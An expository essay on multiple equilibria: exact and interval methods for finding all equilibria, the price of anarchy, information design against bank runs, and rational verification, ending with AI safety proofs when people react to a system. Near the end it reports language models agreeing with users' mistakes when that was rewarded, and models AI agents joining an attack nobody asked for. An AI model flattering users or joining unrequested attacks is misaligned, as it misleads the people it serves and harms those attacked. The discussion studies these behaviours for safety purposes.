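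The same applies to OccBin, a method for models in which the interest rate sometimes hits its floor. It guesses the quarters in which the floor will bind, solves the model with the usual filter, and revises the guess until it matches the solution. In Okano's example, this took 5 to 15 rounds. But OccBin assumes that the economy eventually returns to normal, so it cannot find the paths that lead to the deflationary steady state.

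### Equations that a computer can solve completely

Kubler, Schmedders and Renner (2014), in *Computing All Solutions to Polynomial Equations in Economics*, say that no method can always find all the equilibria of every type of model. A program that only evaluates a function at chosen points can miss a solution between two of them. The notable exception is a model whose equilibria all solve polynomial equations. A polynomial of degree three, for example, has at most three solutions, so anyone who finds three has found them all.

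The bank's equation is of this kind. Let q be the share withdrawing in tenths, so that 10% is q = 1. A forecast then confirms itself when

q³ − 14q² + 49q − 36 = 0.

In 1829 the mathematician Charles Sturm found a way to count the solutions in any range without solving the equation. The method starts with the polynomial and its slope, 3q² − 28q + 49. Dividing the polynomial by the slope and reversing the sign of the remainder gives a positive multiple of 49q − 181. Dividing the slope by that and reversing the sign again leaves a positive number. Each end of the range then gives a list of four signs, one for each expression. The number of solutions in the range is the difference between the number of sign changes in the two lists.

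| Withdrawals | Polynomial | Slope | 49q − 181 | Last number | Sign changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | − | + | − | + | 3 |
| 20% | + | + | − | + | 2 |
| 100% | + | + | + | + | 0 |

The bank therefore has exactly three equilibria, one of them below 20%. The calculation uses only fractions, so it has no rounding error. After the bad news, the 36 in the equation becomes 51, and the same steps give two sign changes at 0% and one at 100%. This leaves only one equilibrium, so the apparent solution at 23.3% was false.

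Most models have many unknowns. Gröbner bases, a tool from algebra, can often reduce such a system to one equation with a single unknown and a formula for each of the others. For example, the equations x² + y² = 5 and xy = 2 become

y⁴ − 5y² + 4 = 0 and x = (5y − y³)/2.

The equation for y has solutions 1, −1, 2 and −2, and each gives one value of x. *Tackling multiplicity of equilibria with Gröbner bases* (2010) explains that this is possible under mild assumptions. Kubler and Schmedders (2010) applied the idea to competitive economies, where each equilibrium corresponds to a zero of a one-variable polynomial, and the zero must also satisfy some inequalities. The computation is exact if the inputs, such as the numbers describing people's preferences, are whole numbers or fractions.

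Algebra can also treat a parameter as a letter instead of a number. In a seminar paper, *Multiplicity of Competitive Equilibria in Semi-Algebraic Exchange Economies*, Kubler and Schmedders developed a test for whether the equilibrium is unique across a whole set of preferences and endowments. Solving the model for individual sets of numbers could not establish this, however many are tried. But Gröbner bases can handle only rather small systems.

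### Following every path

All-solutions homotopy can handle larger polynomial systems. It starts with an easy system whose solutions are all known and gradually changes it into the system of interest, tracking the path of every solution. For the bank, the easy equation could be q³ = 1, which has three solutions, counting complex ones. As its coefficients change into the bank's, the solutions move to 1, 4 and 9. The intermediate equations have randomly chosen complex coefficients, so the paths almost certainly don't meet before the end. After the bad news, one path ends at 9.34 and the other two at the complex numbers 2.33 ± 0.16i, which are not equilibria.

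*Finding all pure-strategy equilibria in games with continuous strategies* (Judd, Renner and Schmedders, 2012) applies the method to a game between two firms that set prices. Each firm has customers who want only its product, and both compete for 2,700 customers who want some of each and care about price. Judd and colleagues removed a square root from the demand formulas by making it a third unknown with its own polynomial equation.

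The system has 62 solutions. Of these, 44 are complex, 9 include a negative number, and in 5 at least one firm could earn more by changing its price slightly. In one of the remaining four, both firms charge 1.76 and each earns about 505. Neither could gain from a small change in price, so a program that checked only small changes might have accepted this as an equilibrium. But either firm could earn about 607 by raising its price to 25.22 and selling mainly to its own customers. Checking for large price changes removed two of the four candidates. In the two equilibria that remain, one firm charges 2.17 and the other 25.16.

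The number of equilibria in which firms do not randomize their prices depends on how many customers they compete for:

| Shared customers | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| 500 to 2,470 | 1 |
| 2,471 to 2,480 | 0 |
| 2,481 to 3,020 | 2 |
| 3,021 to 3,317 | 0 |
| 3,318 to 3,400 | 1 |

In 2012 the method could solve systems of up to a few dozen equations, depending on their degree. In *Finding All Solutions to Dynamic Stochastic Games*, Judd and Schmedders note that games played over time often involve more than a million equations. Many of these games can never return to a state they have left, so they split into a sequence of systems with 100 to 1,000 equations each. If firms gain experience and never lose it, for example, one can solve for the most experienced firms first and work backwards.

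An older kind of path-following can handle thousands of equations, including ones that aren't polynomials. It starts from one known equilibrium and varies one of the model's own parameters, so every point on the path is an equilibrium for some value of the parameter. If the path bends back, it passes through the same value twice, and the model has more than one equilibrium there. Besanko, Doraszelski and colleagues (2010) used this method in *Learning‐by‐Doing, Organizational Forgetting, and Industry Dynamics* to study firms that gain experience but also forget, and found that such an industry can have several equilibria.

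In the bank example, the parameter could be the extra share of depositors who withdraw regardless of what they expect. Starting from the 10% equilibrium, withdrawals rise to 23.3% as this share grows to about 1.5 points. The path then bends back and reaches the second equilibrium, 40%, when the extra share returns to zero. Withdrawals keep rising to 70% as the extra share falls to −3.6 points, meaning fewer depositors withdraw than usual. The path then bends again and reaches the third and last equilibrium, 90%, when the extra share is back at zero.

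With a different parameter it would have found only one. Suppose that insuring a share m of deposits makes depositors less sensitive to each other, so that

g(p) = p − (p − 0.1) × [(p − 0.65)² + m² − 0.0625].

With m = 0 this is the original bank. The 10% equilibrium stays at 10% for every m, so a researcher who starts there and raises m follows a straight line and finds no other equilibria. But with m = 0.15 the bank also has equilibria at 45% and 85%. They lie on a separate curve, which ends when m reaches 0.25 and the two merge at 65%. Judd and colleagues warn that this kind of path-following is not guaranteed to find every equilibrium.

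### Proving that a region is empty

Many models, like the economy with the lamp, contain exponentials and are not polynomial. Interval arithmetic still makes a complete search for their equilibria possible. It calculates with ranges instead of single numbers, and rounds every range outwards so that it always contains the true value.

When withdrawals at the bank are between 50% and 80%, p − 0.1 is between 0.4 and 0.7, p − 0.4 is between 0.1 and 0.4, and p − 0.9 is between −0.4 and −0.1. Their product is therefore between −0.112 and −0.004. Since it cannot be zero, there is no equilibrium in that range, even at values that no program has tested.

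Close to an equilibrium, the product's range includes zero, so the program uses the slope of g instead. Between 88% and 92%, the same kind of calculation shows that the slope is between 0.43 and 0.77. A curve with a slope below 1 can cross the diagonal only once, and g is above the diagonal at 88% and below it at 92%, so there is exactly one equilibrium between them. If the tests are inconclusive for a range, the program splits it and tests each part.

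Computing time rises quickly with the number of unknowns. Splitting the range of each of ten unknowns into 100 pieces gives 10²⁰ boxes, though a good program discards large blocks early. The method can also fail to finish when a curve touches the diagonal without crossing it, because however small the box around that point, the program can't determine whether it contains an equilibrium.

### Games that repeat forever

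A game that goes on forever may have infinitely many equilibria, too many to list. In 1990 Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti showed how to find the set of all payoffs that equilibria can produce. Their method starts with a set large enough to contain all of these payoffs. Each round then keeps only the payoffs that players could get by acting in their own interest today, if the rewards and punishments promised for later come from the current set.

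For example, suppose two shops each earn 4 a period if both charge high prices and 2 if both charge low ones. If one undercuts the other, it earns 6 and the other earns 0. To keep the set one-dimensional, consider only plans in which both shops do the same. Each shop's value is 0.6 times today's profit plus 0.4 times its value from tomorrow on, so it must lie between 2 and 4. A shop that keeps its price high gets at most 4, whereas undercutting and then suffering the worst punishment gives 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 2 = 4.4. Both shops must therefore charge low prices today, so the value is at most 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.8. The next round lowers this limit to 2.32, and further rounds bring it towards 2. If the weight on the future were 0.6 instead, undercutting would give only 3.6, and the range would stay at 2 to 4.

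The set from each round contains all the equilibrium payoffs, so stopping early still gives a valid bound. In 2003 Kenneth Judd, Sevin Yeltekin and James Conklin turned this into a practical method that places the true set between an inner and an outer polygon. The gap between the polygons shows how large the remaining error could be.

### How hard is the problem in general?

Finding one equilibrium of the bank takes very little computation. Because g(p) − p is positive at 0% and negative at 100%, a program can repeatedly halve the interval where the sign changes, and after 20 halvings it has located an equilibrium to within a millionth. Nobody knows a comparably fast method for models with many unknowns. Computer scientists have shown that finding a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone, is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution,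 often for reasons like Brouwer's theorem, but no known method solves all of them quickly.

Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, proved the same about the stable models of the last section. When Perdomo and colleagues' ratio εβ/γ is below 1, there is one stable model and retraining finds it. Once the ratio is even slightly above 1, finding even one approximately stable model is PPAD-complete. With the paper's constants, an accuracy of 0.001 is already hard to guarantee at a ratio of about 1.07. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, extend the result for ratios below 1 to several models that affect each other's data.

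This is true even with squared error and outcomes that respond linearly to the model. Without further restrictions, the problem would be a set of linear equations and easy to solve. It becomes hard when the parameters must stay within bounds. Anagnostides and colleagues also show that if designers can learn how people react only by trying a model and retraining it, the number of trials they need can grow exponentially with the number of parameters, whatever method they use. These results are for the worst case. The bank's ratio is 1.16, and its equilibria are easy to find because its forecast is a single number.

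Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel showed in 1989 that deciding whether a two-player game has a unique Nash equilibrium is computationally hard. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm later gave a simpler way to see why. They showed how to turn any logical puzzle of a standard type into a game that has one obvious equilibrium, and has others exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast test for uniqueness would therefore also determine quickly whether such puzzles can be solved, and most computer scientists believe that no fast method for doing so exists.

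Finding all the equilibria is easier in some kinds of games. *Finding all equilibria in games of strategic complements* (Echenique, 2007) presents a simple and fast algorithm for games in which each player wants to do more when the others do more, such as depositors deciding whether to run on a bank. The algorithm finds every equilibrium in which players do not randomize.

Equilibria with randomization can be so numerous that even writing them down takes too long. Suppose two people earn a bonus if they pick the same one of 13 otherwise equally good numbers. It is an equilibrium for both to randomize evenly over the same group of numbers, whichever group that is, so there are 2¹³ − 1 = 8,191 equilibria in which both follow the same strategy. Adding one more number would roughly double the total.

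Manning and Horton met this problem when they compared people's choices in their invented games with equilibrium predictions. One of the 1,500 games they sampled had 10,051 equilibria in which both players follow the same strategy. Only 467 of the 1,487 games for which their method produced a prediction had just one such equilibrium. For the rest, a list of all the equilibria was not enough to give a prediction, so they selected one with a procedure that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten published in 1988. It favours equilibria that are better for both players or safer when each is unsure what the other will do.

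## How can something be proved about every equilibrium?

A game can have too many equilibria to list, but researchers can still prove some claims about all of them. Computer scientists have bounded how bad the worst equilibrium can be, economists have looked for rules and announcements that leave no bad equilibrium, and researchers in software verification have written programs that search for an equilibrium in which a claim fails.

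### The price of anarchy

In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou described drivers choosing between two roads. In the modern version of his example, one road always takes an hour, and the other takes x hours when a share x of the drivers use it. The second road is never slower than the first, so everyone takes it and drives for an hour. If the drivers split evenly between the roads, half would drive for an hour and the others for 30 minutes, an average of 45 minutes.

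The price of anarchy is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. Here it is 60/45, or 4/3. Sakos (2025), in *Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy*, shows that it is at most 4/3 in every road network where each road's travel time is a constant plus a multiple of its traffic, provided each driver is a negligible part of the traffic.

The ratio can be higher if each driver affects the others noticeably. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol drive lorries on six roads, with one hill road and one valley road belonging to each driver. Each road takes one hour for every lorry on it. A driver's short route uses the driver's own two roads. The long route uses the other two drivers' hill roads and the next driver's valley road, where Bob comes after Ann, Carol after Bob, and Ann after Carol.

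If all three take their short routes, each trip takes 2 hours, and nobody wants to change. If all three take their long routes, each hill road carries two lorries and each valley road carries one, so each trip takes 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 hours. If Ann switched to her short route, she would be the third lorry on her hill road and the second on her valley road, so her trip would still take 5 hours. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria, and the price of anarchy is 15/6, or 2.5.

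### Bounding every equilibrium at once

Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, bounds the price of anarchy without finding any equilibrium. Let C be the total cost of any outcome and C\* the total cost of the best outcome. Suppose each player in turn switches to her action in the best outcome while the others keep their original actions, and add up each player's cost after her own switch. Roughgarden calls a game smooth, with numbers L and M, if this sum is at most L × C\* + M × C for every starting outcome.

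In an equilibrium, nobody gains by switching. The actual total cost is therefore no more than the sum, so

C ≤ L × C\* + M × C, and therefore C ≤ L/(1 − M) × C\*,

as long as M is below 1.

To find L and M for the lorries, suppose y drivers use a certain road in the best outcome and z use it in the equilibrium. Any driver who switches to the road finds at most z + 1 lorries there, including her own, so the y drivers would spend at most y(z + 1) hours on it between them. For whole numbers,

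y(z + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)z².

The drivers on that road spend a total of y² hours on it in the best outcome and z² in the equilibrium. Adding up the times over all roads therefore gives L = 5/3 and M = 1/3, so the bound is (5/3)/(2/3) = 5/2. The same bound holds for any number of drivers and any network, even if roads also have a fixed travel time. No example can be worse than the three lorries, where the two sides of the inequality are equal on every road.

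In Pigou's example a single driver adds negligible traffic, so yz replaces y(z + 1). Since yz ≤ y² + z²/4, L is 1, M is 1/4 and the bound is 4/3.

The proof uses only one property of equilibrium, that no player would do better, on average, by always choosing her part of the best outcome. This is also true in a correlated equilibrium, where a mediator draws an outcome at random and privately recommends an action to each player, and everyone does best by following the recommendation. A public signal that selects among equilibria is a special case, so a sunspot of this kind cannot raise the average cost above the bound. For example, if a coin toss sends all three lorries onto their short routes or all onto their long ones, the average trip takes 3.5 hours.

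Roughgarden proves that the same bound applies to the average cost when players never reach an equilibrium but learn without regret, apart from an error that shrinks to zero. Learning without regret means that, over a long period, a player's average cost is no higher than if she had always chosen the best single action. Simple learning rules can guarantee this whatever the other players do.

People can learn without regret and still behave oddly, as an example adapted from Roughgarden shows. Four shoppers use six tills, and each waits one minute for every shopper at her till, including herself. They use tills 1, 3 and 5 one day and tills 2, 4 and 6 the next. Two of them share a till each day, taking turns, and each waits 1.5 minutes on average. A shopper who always went to the same till would also average 1.5 minutes, so nobody has any regret. But anyone who noticed the pattern could go to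 an empty till every day and wait only one minute.

Small mistakes weaken the bound only gradually. If the lorry drivers put up with trips that take up to 10% longer than their best alternative, the bound rises from 2.5 to about 2.9. That matters because people in experiments often ignored small losses.

Other games have no useful bound of this kind. In some models of network formation, one player's switch can disconnect the network, which has infinite cost, so no values of L and M work. When players don't know each other's costs, the bounds still hold if those costs are statistically independent, but not in general if they are correlated (Roughgarden 2014, *The Price of Anarchy in Games of Incomplete Information*).

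A bound on the total also does not limit what one person can lose. Diamond's bank pays its 100 depositors a total of 168 dollars without a run and 100 dollars in a run, a ratio of only 1.68. But in the run, about 22 depositors get nothing.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) applies the method to decision-makers who may all rely on the same ranking algorithm. When the method is applied to payoffs instead of costs, the bound is L/(1 + M). Under a condition on the rankings, L and M are both 1, so self-interested choices achieve at least half the best possible total payoff.

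### Designing for the worst equilibrium

A designer can try to change a game so that every equilibrium is good. Economists call this full implementation, whereas partial implementation requires only that some equilibrium is good. Eric Maskin studied when full implementation is possible in a paper he first circulated in 1977. In the Diamond–Dybvig model of banking, deposit insurance fully implements the outcome without a run.

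Maskin found a condition that any fully implementable goal must satisfy. Suppose an outcome meets the goal, and people's preferences then change without lowering that outcome relative to any alternative in anyone's ranking. The outcome must still meet the goal, because the behaviour that led to it is still an equilibrium.

King Solomon's problem fails this test. He wants to give a baby to its mother, who is either Ruth or Leah. Either way, Ruth's first choice is to get the baby. If Leah is the mother, she would rather let Ruth have the baby than see it cut in two, but if Ruth is the mother, Leah would rather see it cut. Giving the baby to Ruth therefore ranks at least as high with both women when Leah is the mother as when Ruth is. Any rules with an equilibrium that gives Ruth the baby when she is the mother also have one that gives it to her when Leah is. Maskin showed that with three or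 more people his condition is almost enough for full implementation.

A designer who cannot change the rules may still control what people know. Suppose two large depositors are deciding whether to leave a bank, which has a 20% chance of being strong. If the bank is strong, a depositor who stays is better off than if she had left, by 3 if the other stays and by 1 if the other leaves. If it is weak, she is worse off by 1 if the other stays and by 3 if the other leaves. With no further information both leave, because staying makes a depositor worse off by 0.2 on average even if the other stays.

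A regulator who wants both depositors to stay can test the bank. She passes every strong bank and commits in advance to passing a certain share of weak ones. The largest share she can pass depends on which equilibrium she expects:

| The regulator's plan | Weak banks that pass | Chance that both stay |
|---|---|---|
| Pass only strong banks | 0% | 20% |
| Public result, expecting the worst equilibrium | 8% | 27% |
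| Private messages, expecting the worst equilibrium | 25% | 40% |
| Public result, hoping for the best equilibrium | 75% | 80% |

If the regulator assumes that depositors will choose the equilibrium she prefers, a quarter of the banks that pass are strong, which is just enough to make staying worthwhile for a depositor who expects the other to stay. But a run is also an equilibrium. To rule it out with a public result, she must make staying worthwhile even for a depositor who expects the other to leave, so she can pass hardly any weak banks. The percentages in the two worst-case rows are limits, and she has to keep slightly below them.

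She can do better with private messages. When a bank passes, each depositor gets a numbered letter. The two numbers always differ by one, and the lowest pair, 1 and 2, is sent only when the bank is strong. A depositor with letter 1 therefore stays whatever the other does. A depositor with letter 2 thinks the other is about equally likely to have letter 1, and so stay, or to have letter 3. Even if that depositor expects anyone with letter 3 to leave, staying gains an average of 2 at a strong bank and loses 2 at a weak one. Staying is therefore worthwhile as long as slightly more than half the passing banks are strong. A depositor with letter 3 then stays for the same reason, and so on.

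Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2024), in *Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games*, show that such plans succeed only if there is a random order of the players in which each is willing to act even if she expects only those before her to act. In a broad class of these games, the best plan for a designer who expects the worst equilibrium has everyone do the same thing. Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2022) show that, with very many similar players, simple signals like those in global games are enough.

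Nicolas Inostroza and Alessandro Pavan studied public stress tests for banks whose creditors also have private information. They found that the best test leaves each creditor certain of what the others will do but uncertain how strong the bank is.

A designer who can keep sending information may be able to do as well in the worst equilibrium as in the best. In Koh, Sanguanmoo and Uzui (2024), *Informational Puts*, the designer stays silent as long as people choose the action she wants. If they begin to lose faith, she releases public information that is likely to restore it but is not conclusive. The paper shows that any outcome she could achieve in some equilibrium can then be the only equilibrium, and that she never has a reason to abandon the plan. The result applies to games with two actions in which people want to do what others do.

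### Checking a claim by computer

Engineers verify software by model checking. They write a requirement in a temporal logic, a formal language for claims about time such as "two robots are never in the same place" or "every request is eventually granted". A program then searches a graph of all the states the system can enter for a path that violates the requirement. If the system contains several agents with their own goals, many of these paths would require an agent to act against its interests. Rational verification therefore checks only the paths that can result from a Nash equilibrium.

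E-Nash is the problem of deciding whether a claim holds in some equilibrium, and A-Nash is the problem of deciding whether it holds in all of them. At the bank in the running example, the claim that fewer than 20% of depositors withdraw is true in some equilibrium but not in all. A program can solve A-Nash by searching for an equilibrium that violates the claim, and any it finds is a counterexample the designer can study.

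Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis*, built a tool called EVE that answers both questions. EVE considers every group of agents who might achieve their goals. For each agent outside the group, it finds the states from which the others could prevent that agent from succeeding. It then looks for a path on which the group succeeds and any other agent who deviated would end up in one of those states. Such a path is an equilibrium because no agent would gain by deviating.

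They tested EVE on servers that alternate between helping customers and exchanging updates, where each server's goal is to keep exchanging updates forever. The claim was that in every equilibrium at least one server keeps returning to its customers. EVE confirmed it for up to six servers on a desktop computer:

| Servers | States | Time to find whether an equilibrium exists | Time to check the claim in all equilibria |
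|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 0.4 seconds | 1.4 seconds |
| 6 | 64 | 17 seconds | 5.6 minutes |
| 7 | 128 | 3.4 minutes | More than 2 hours |
| 8 | 256 | 78 minutes | More than 2 hours |

In another test, two robots had to reach opposite corners of a grid. On a seven-by-seven grid with 21 obstacles, EVE took about 49 seconds on average to look for an equilibrium in which they never collide. Finding one would not guarantee that the robots are safe. Their goals are only to reach the corners, so a path on which they collide and then both arrive would also be an equilibrium, which only A-Nash would reveal.

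If a system has no equilibrium, the answer to A-Nash is yes for every claim, including "the robots always collide". For this case, Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard (2023), in *Rational Verification and Checking for Nash and Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Graph Games*, propose a stricter test that requires the claim to hold whenever the agents are as close to equilibrium as the system allows.

The running times reflect a theoretical limit. With goals in the usual temporal logic, both problems are 2EXPTIME-complete, so the worst-case time can grow like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, where n increases with the length of the goals. This is 256 at n = 3 and more than four billion at n = 5. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2022) show in *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* that, for a fixed number of agents, the time grows only polynomially with the size of the system if goals and claims all have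 the form "if these things keep happening, those things keep happening".

No algorithm can always give an answer if agents see only part of what is going on. Brice and colleagues prove that the same is true if each agent has to keep a resource such as fuel from running out.

Even checking one proposed equilibrium can be hard. Rajasekaran and Vardi (2026), in *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems*, study this problem for games with chance events and a fixed number of steps. It is EXPTIME-complete for Nash equilibria. It is apparently easier for subgame-perfect equilibria, which are the Nash equilibria in which people would actually carry out their threats. A claim that holds in all Nash equilibria therefore also holds in all subgame-perfect ones.

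EVE requires each agent's exact goal and assumes that all agents see everything. The regulator in the stress-test example also needs to know the depositors' payoffs, and her private letters work only if depositors understand how she chooses the numbers and can follow a long chain of reasoning. A price of anarchy bound requires much less information. The bound of 5/2 depends only on the general form of the travel times and holds for any number of drivers, but it limits only the total travel time and cannot rule out a particular event.

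### Are worst-case results too pessimistic?

The worst case may occur only under very particular conditions. In Pigou's example, the ratio is 4/3 only when there is exactly enough traffic to make the second road as slow as the first. With half as much traffic the equilibrium is already the best outcome, and with twice as much the ratio is 1.14. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) proves that in many networks the ratio approaches 1 in both very light and very heavy traffic, though it also gives examples where the ratio never does.

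Estimates for real roads depend on the method. *How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (2017) found that Singapore students' car journeys took 1.94 times as long as the fastest trips Google suggested in light traffic, and 1.40 times as long as the fastest it suggested in heavy traffic. *When is selfish routing bad?* cites an estimate of between 1.11 and 1.22 for an upper bound on the price of anarchy in Singapore. Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues (2016), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, estimated drivers' demand and preferences from traffic data for eastern Massachusetts, so that planners could calculate the price of anarchy for that network instead of relying on a general bound.

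The worst equilibrium may also be one that people would never reach. If each of the other two lorry drivers has a 1% chance of taking the short route, Ann's long route takes 5.01 hours on average and her short one 4.97. The long route is worse whenever she has any doubt that the others will take it too. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, prove that the equilibria which make such bounds tight are generally unstable, and that natural learning rules reach them from almost no starting point.

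Preparing for the worst can therefore waste opportunities. In the stress-test example, the cautious plan keeps both depositors at the bank 40% of the time. The hopeful plan keeps them there 80% of the time if no run follows a pass, so it does better on average unless runs follow more than half of passes.

An average is the wrong guide when a single failure would be disastrous. Data also describe only the equilibrium that people were in at the time. A city deciding whether to charge a toll should probably use the measurements, but a regulator who must be sure that no run occurs cannot rely on them, because a bank can go years without a run even when a run is also an equilibrium.

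A more basic difficulty is that the ratio depends on how costs are counted. If each lorry driver received compensation worth 1.9 hours whatever route she took, nobody would drive differently, but the costs would fall from 5 and 2 hours to 3.1 and 0.1, and the price of anarchy would rise from 2.5 to 31. Piliouras and colleagues show that it has no upper limit if costs can include negative terms like this compensation, even when every cost stays positive. Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, object to adding up different people's costs at all. They multiply payoffs instead, and obtain bounds that do not depend on the units.

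Worst-case bounds can also be too optimistic, because people may never settle into an equilibrium or learn without regret. Suppose the travel time on each of two identical roads is proportional to its traffic. In equilibrium half the drivers take each road, which is also the best outcome. But if everyone takes whichever road was empty yesterday, all the traffic is on one road every day and trips take twice as long. If travel times rise with the fourth power of traffic, trips take 16 times as long as in the best outcome, whereas the bound for equilibria is about 2.2 times. Piliouras and colleagues prove that standard learning rules can lead to swings like these if drivers react strongly enough to delays.

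## What must a safety proof cover when people react to the system?

Some researchers want mathematical proofs that AI systems will be safe among people, whose payoffs and beliefs nobody can write down exactly. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that testing alone cannot give enough confidence in a system that could do great harm. For example, a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in probably fails less than once in a million miles. But that estimate may no longer hold if other drivers get used to such cars and become more aggressive around them.

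The proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or gives an upper limit on the probability that it does not. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where possible it should over-approximate, which means including everything that could happen, even if it also includes some things that could not. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to understand, so they suggest listing a set of possible behaviours for each person and having the verifier check the specification against all of them.

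Suppose an AI system at the bank in the running example publishes a forecast of withdrawals every morning, always equal to the previous day's count, and depositors believe it. The safety specification is that withdrawals stay at or below 20%. An engineer builds the world model from ten years of records, in which about 10% of depositors withdrew each day, and the verifier confirms that the model meets the specification. The proof is correct for a bank whose depositors expect 10% to withdraw, but it does not cover the same bank when they expect 90%.

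A safety proof could include a bank run in its list of possible behaviours. But if the list allows any depositor to withdraw on any day, no bank is safe, so there is no safety to prove. A useful proof has to exclude some behaviour and justify the exclusion. None of the eight examples in Dalrymple and colleagues' paper, which range from translating computer code to stabilizing the climate, involves multiple equilibria.

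### Proving that there is only one equilibrium

If a system has only one equilibrium, a proof about that equilibrium covers them all. This approach fails for the bank, which has three equilibria, but it can work for forecasters who learn from data that they all influence, such as lenders whose interest rates affect the same borrowers. Mahrous and Di Pietro use a matrix that records how far a change in one forecaster's model can move another's best model. Its spectral radius is the factor by which changes eventually grow or shrink with each round of retraining. If the spectral radius is below 1, there is exactly one stable set of models, and retraining converges to it from any starting point.

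For example, a one-point change in lender B's forecast might move lender A's best forecast by up to two points, while a one-point change in A's moves B's by up to 0.3. A change that passes from one lender to the other and back then shrinks to at most 0.6 of its size, so the spectral radius is the square root of 0.6, or about 0.77. An older condition, which combines all the entries into a single number without regard to who affects whom, gives about 2.02, which is too large to guarantee anything.

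Forecast errors can grow before they disappear, even when there is only one equilibrium. If B's forecast starts one point too high, A's can be two points too high after the next retraining. The matrix is also hard to measure because each entry describes how one learner would respond to models that another has not used, and outside events may affect both learners at once.

A proof that no second equilibrium exists is stronger than a search that finds none, and *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) provides both. A mean field game has so many players that each responds only to the crowd as a whole. Here the players are AI agents deciding whether to join an attack that nobody asked them to make. Joining helps an agent only if the scorer grades strictly, which the agents think has probability π. An agent therefore gains by joining only if π times the possible benefit exceeds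 (1 − π) times the perceived risk. For example, if the benefit is at most 1.5 and the risk is 0.5, π must be above 25%. Graber proves that at or below this threshold no agent gains by joining, whatever the others do, so the only equilibrium is the one in which nobody joins.

He has no such theorem above the threshold. Instead he solved the model for 4,236 combinations of parameters, starting once with nobody attacking and once with everybody attacking. Both starts always led to the same equilibrium, but he notes that this is "not a uniqueness theorem". When he changed the model so that attackers could make a discovery that helped everyone else attack, the two starts led to different equilibria for 9.1% of the combinations. Some of these second equilibria, including all those that fitted the real incident well, disappeared when he used shorter time steps, so a search can also find false equilibria.

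At the bank, the same search could prove that there is only one equilibrium. Because withdrawals rise with expected withdrawals, repeated correction from 0% climbs to the lowest equilibrium, and correction from 100% falls to the highest. If both reached the same point, there could be no other equilibrium. In Graber's model, an extra attacker can make joining more or less attractive, depending on the parameters, so agreement between two starts is only evidence of a single equilibrium.

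### Proving the claim in every equilibrium

The claim that withdrawals stay at or below 20% is false at two of the bank's three equilibria, 40% and 90%. Any claim that holds at all three has to be weak, such as "at most 90% withdraw".

A claim can also be true in every equilibrium but false most of the time. In the only equilibrium of the two-road example, neither road carries more than 60% of the traffic. But if the station first forecasts 80% for one road and then keeps correcting its forecast, traffic swings back and forth between the roads, and each day one of them carries more than 60%.

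Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, propose a stricter test that covers such cycles. They study an AI system that learns from the results of its own actions but whose possible theories of the world may not include the true one. The test starts with every action the system could take. It keeps only those that would be best under some theory the system could come to hold by taking actions still in the set, and repeats this step until no more actions drop out. The remaining set contains every action the system could go on taking in the long run, even if its behavior never settles. Xu and colleagues call the system safe only if this set contains no unsafe action. They criticize Dalrymple and colleagues' definition because it checks a fixed system against a fixed world model and so ignores where later learning may lead.

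Experiments tested the theory on language models from six families. In one game, a model could either answer honestly or agree with a user's mistake, and each choice earned a reward with its own probability. The models reliably chose honesty only when it was rewarded more than half the time and agreement less than half the time. When both choices were usually rewarded, some runs settled on honesty and others on agreement. When both usually went unrewarded, the models kept switching.

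When depositors reason about one another, this kind of elimination leaves every value from 10% to 90%, so the claim about the bank would be rejected. But the published theory does not quite fit the bank, because it describes one learner whose surroundings respond in a fixed way. It also covers only behaviour that lasts, while a bank can fail in two days.

### Proving it for every state the bank can reach

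A claim that is false in some equilibrium can still hold forever if the bank never reaches that equilibrium. Suppose each day's count equals g(p) plus a shock, such as a payday or a storm, where p is that morning's forecast and g is increasing. If g(20%) is 18.6% and no shock adds more than 1.4 points, any forecast of at most 20% leads to a count of at most 20%. The next forecast is then also at most 20%, and the same argument applies the next day.

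A range is invariant if a process that enters it can never leave. The proof holds for every sequence of shocks within the limit, even one chosen by an enemy. The engineer has to show that a forecast of 20% or less never leads more than 18.6% of depositors to withdraw, but doesn't need to know what they would do after a forecast of 50%.

Other ranges tolerate shocks of different sizes:

| Range of withdrawals | Largest daily shock it tolerates |
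|---|---|
| 0% to 15% | 0.94 points |
| 0% to 20% | 1.40 points |
| 0% to 23.3% | 1.48 points |
| 0% to 30% | 1.20 points |
| 0% to 40% | none |

No range of withdrawals that ends below 40% can withstand shocks of more than 1.48 points a day. This is why the calm equilibrium disappeared in the first section, when bad news made an extra 1.5% of depositors withdraw every day. Shocks of 2 points a day would take withdrawals from 10% to above 20% on the tenth day and above 40% on the 36th. After that, the run would continue even if the shocks stopped.

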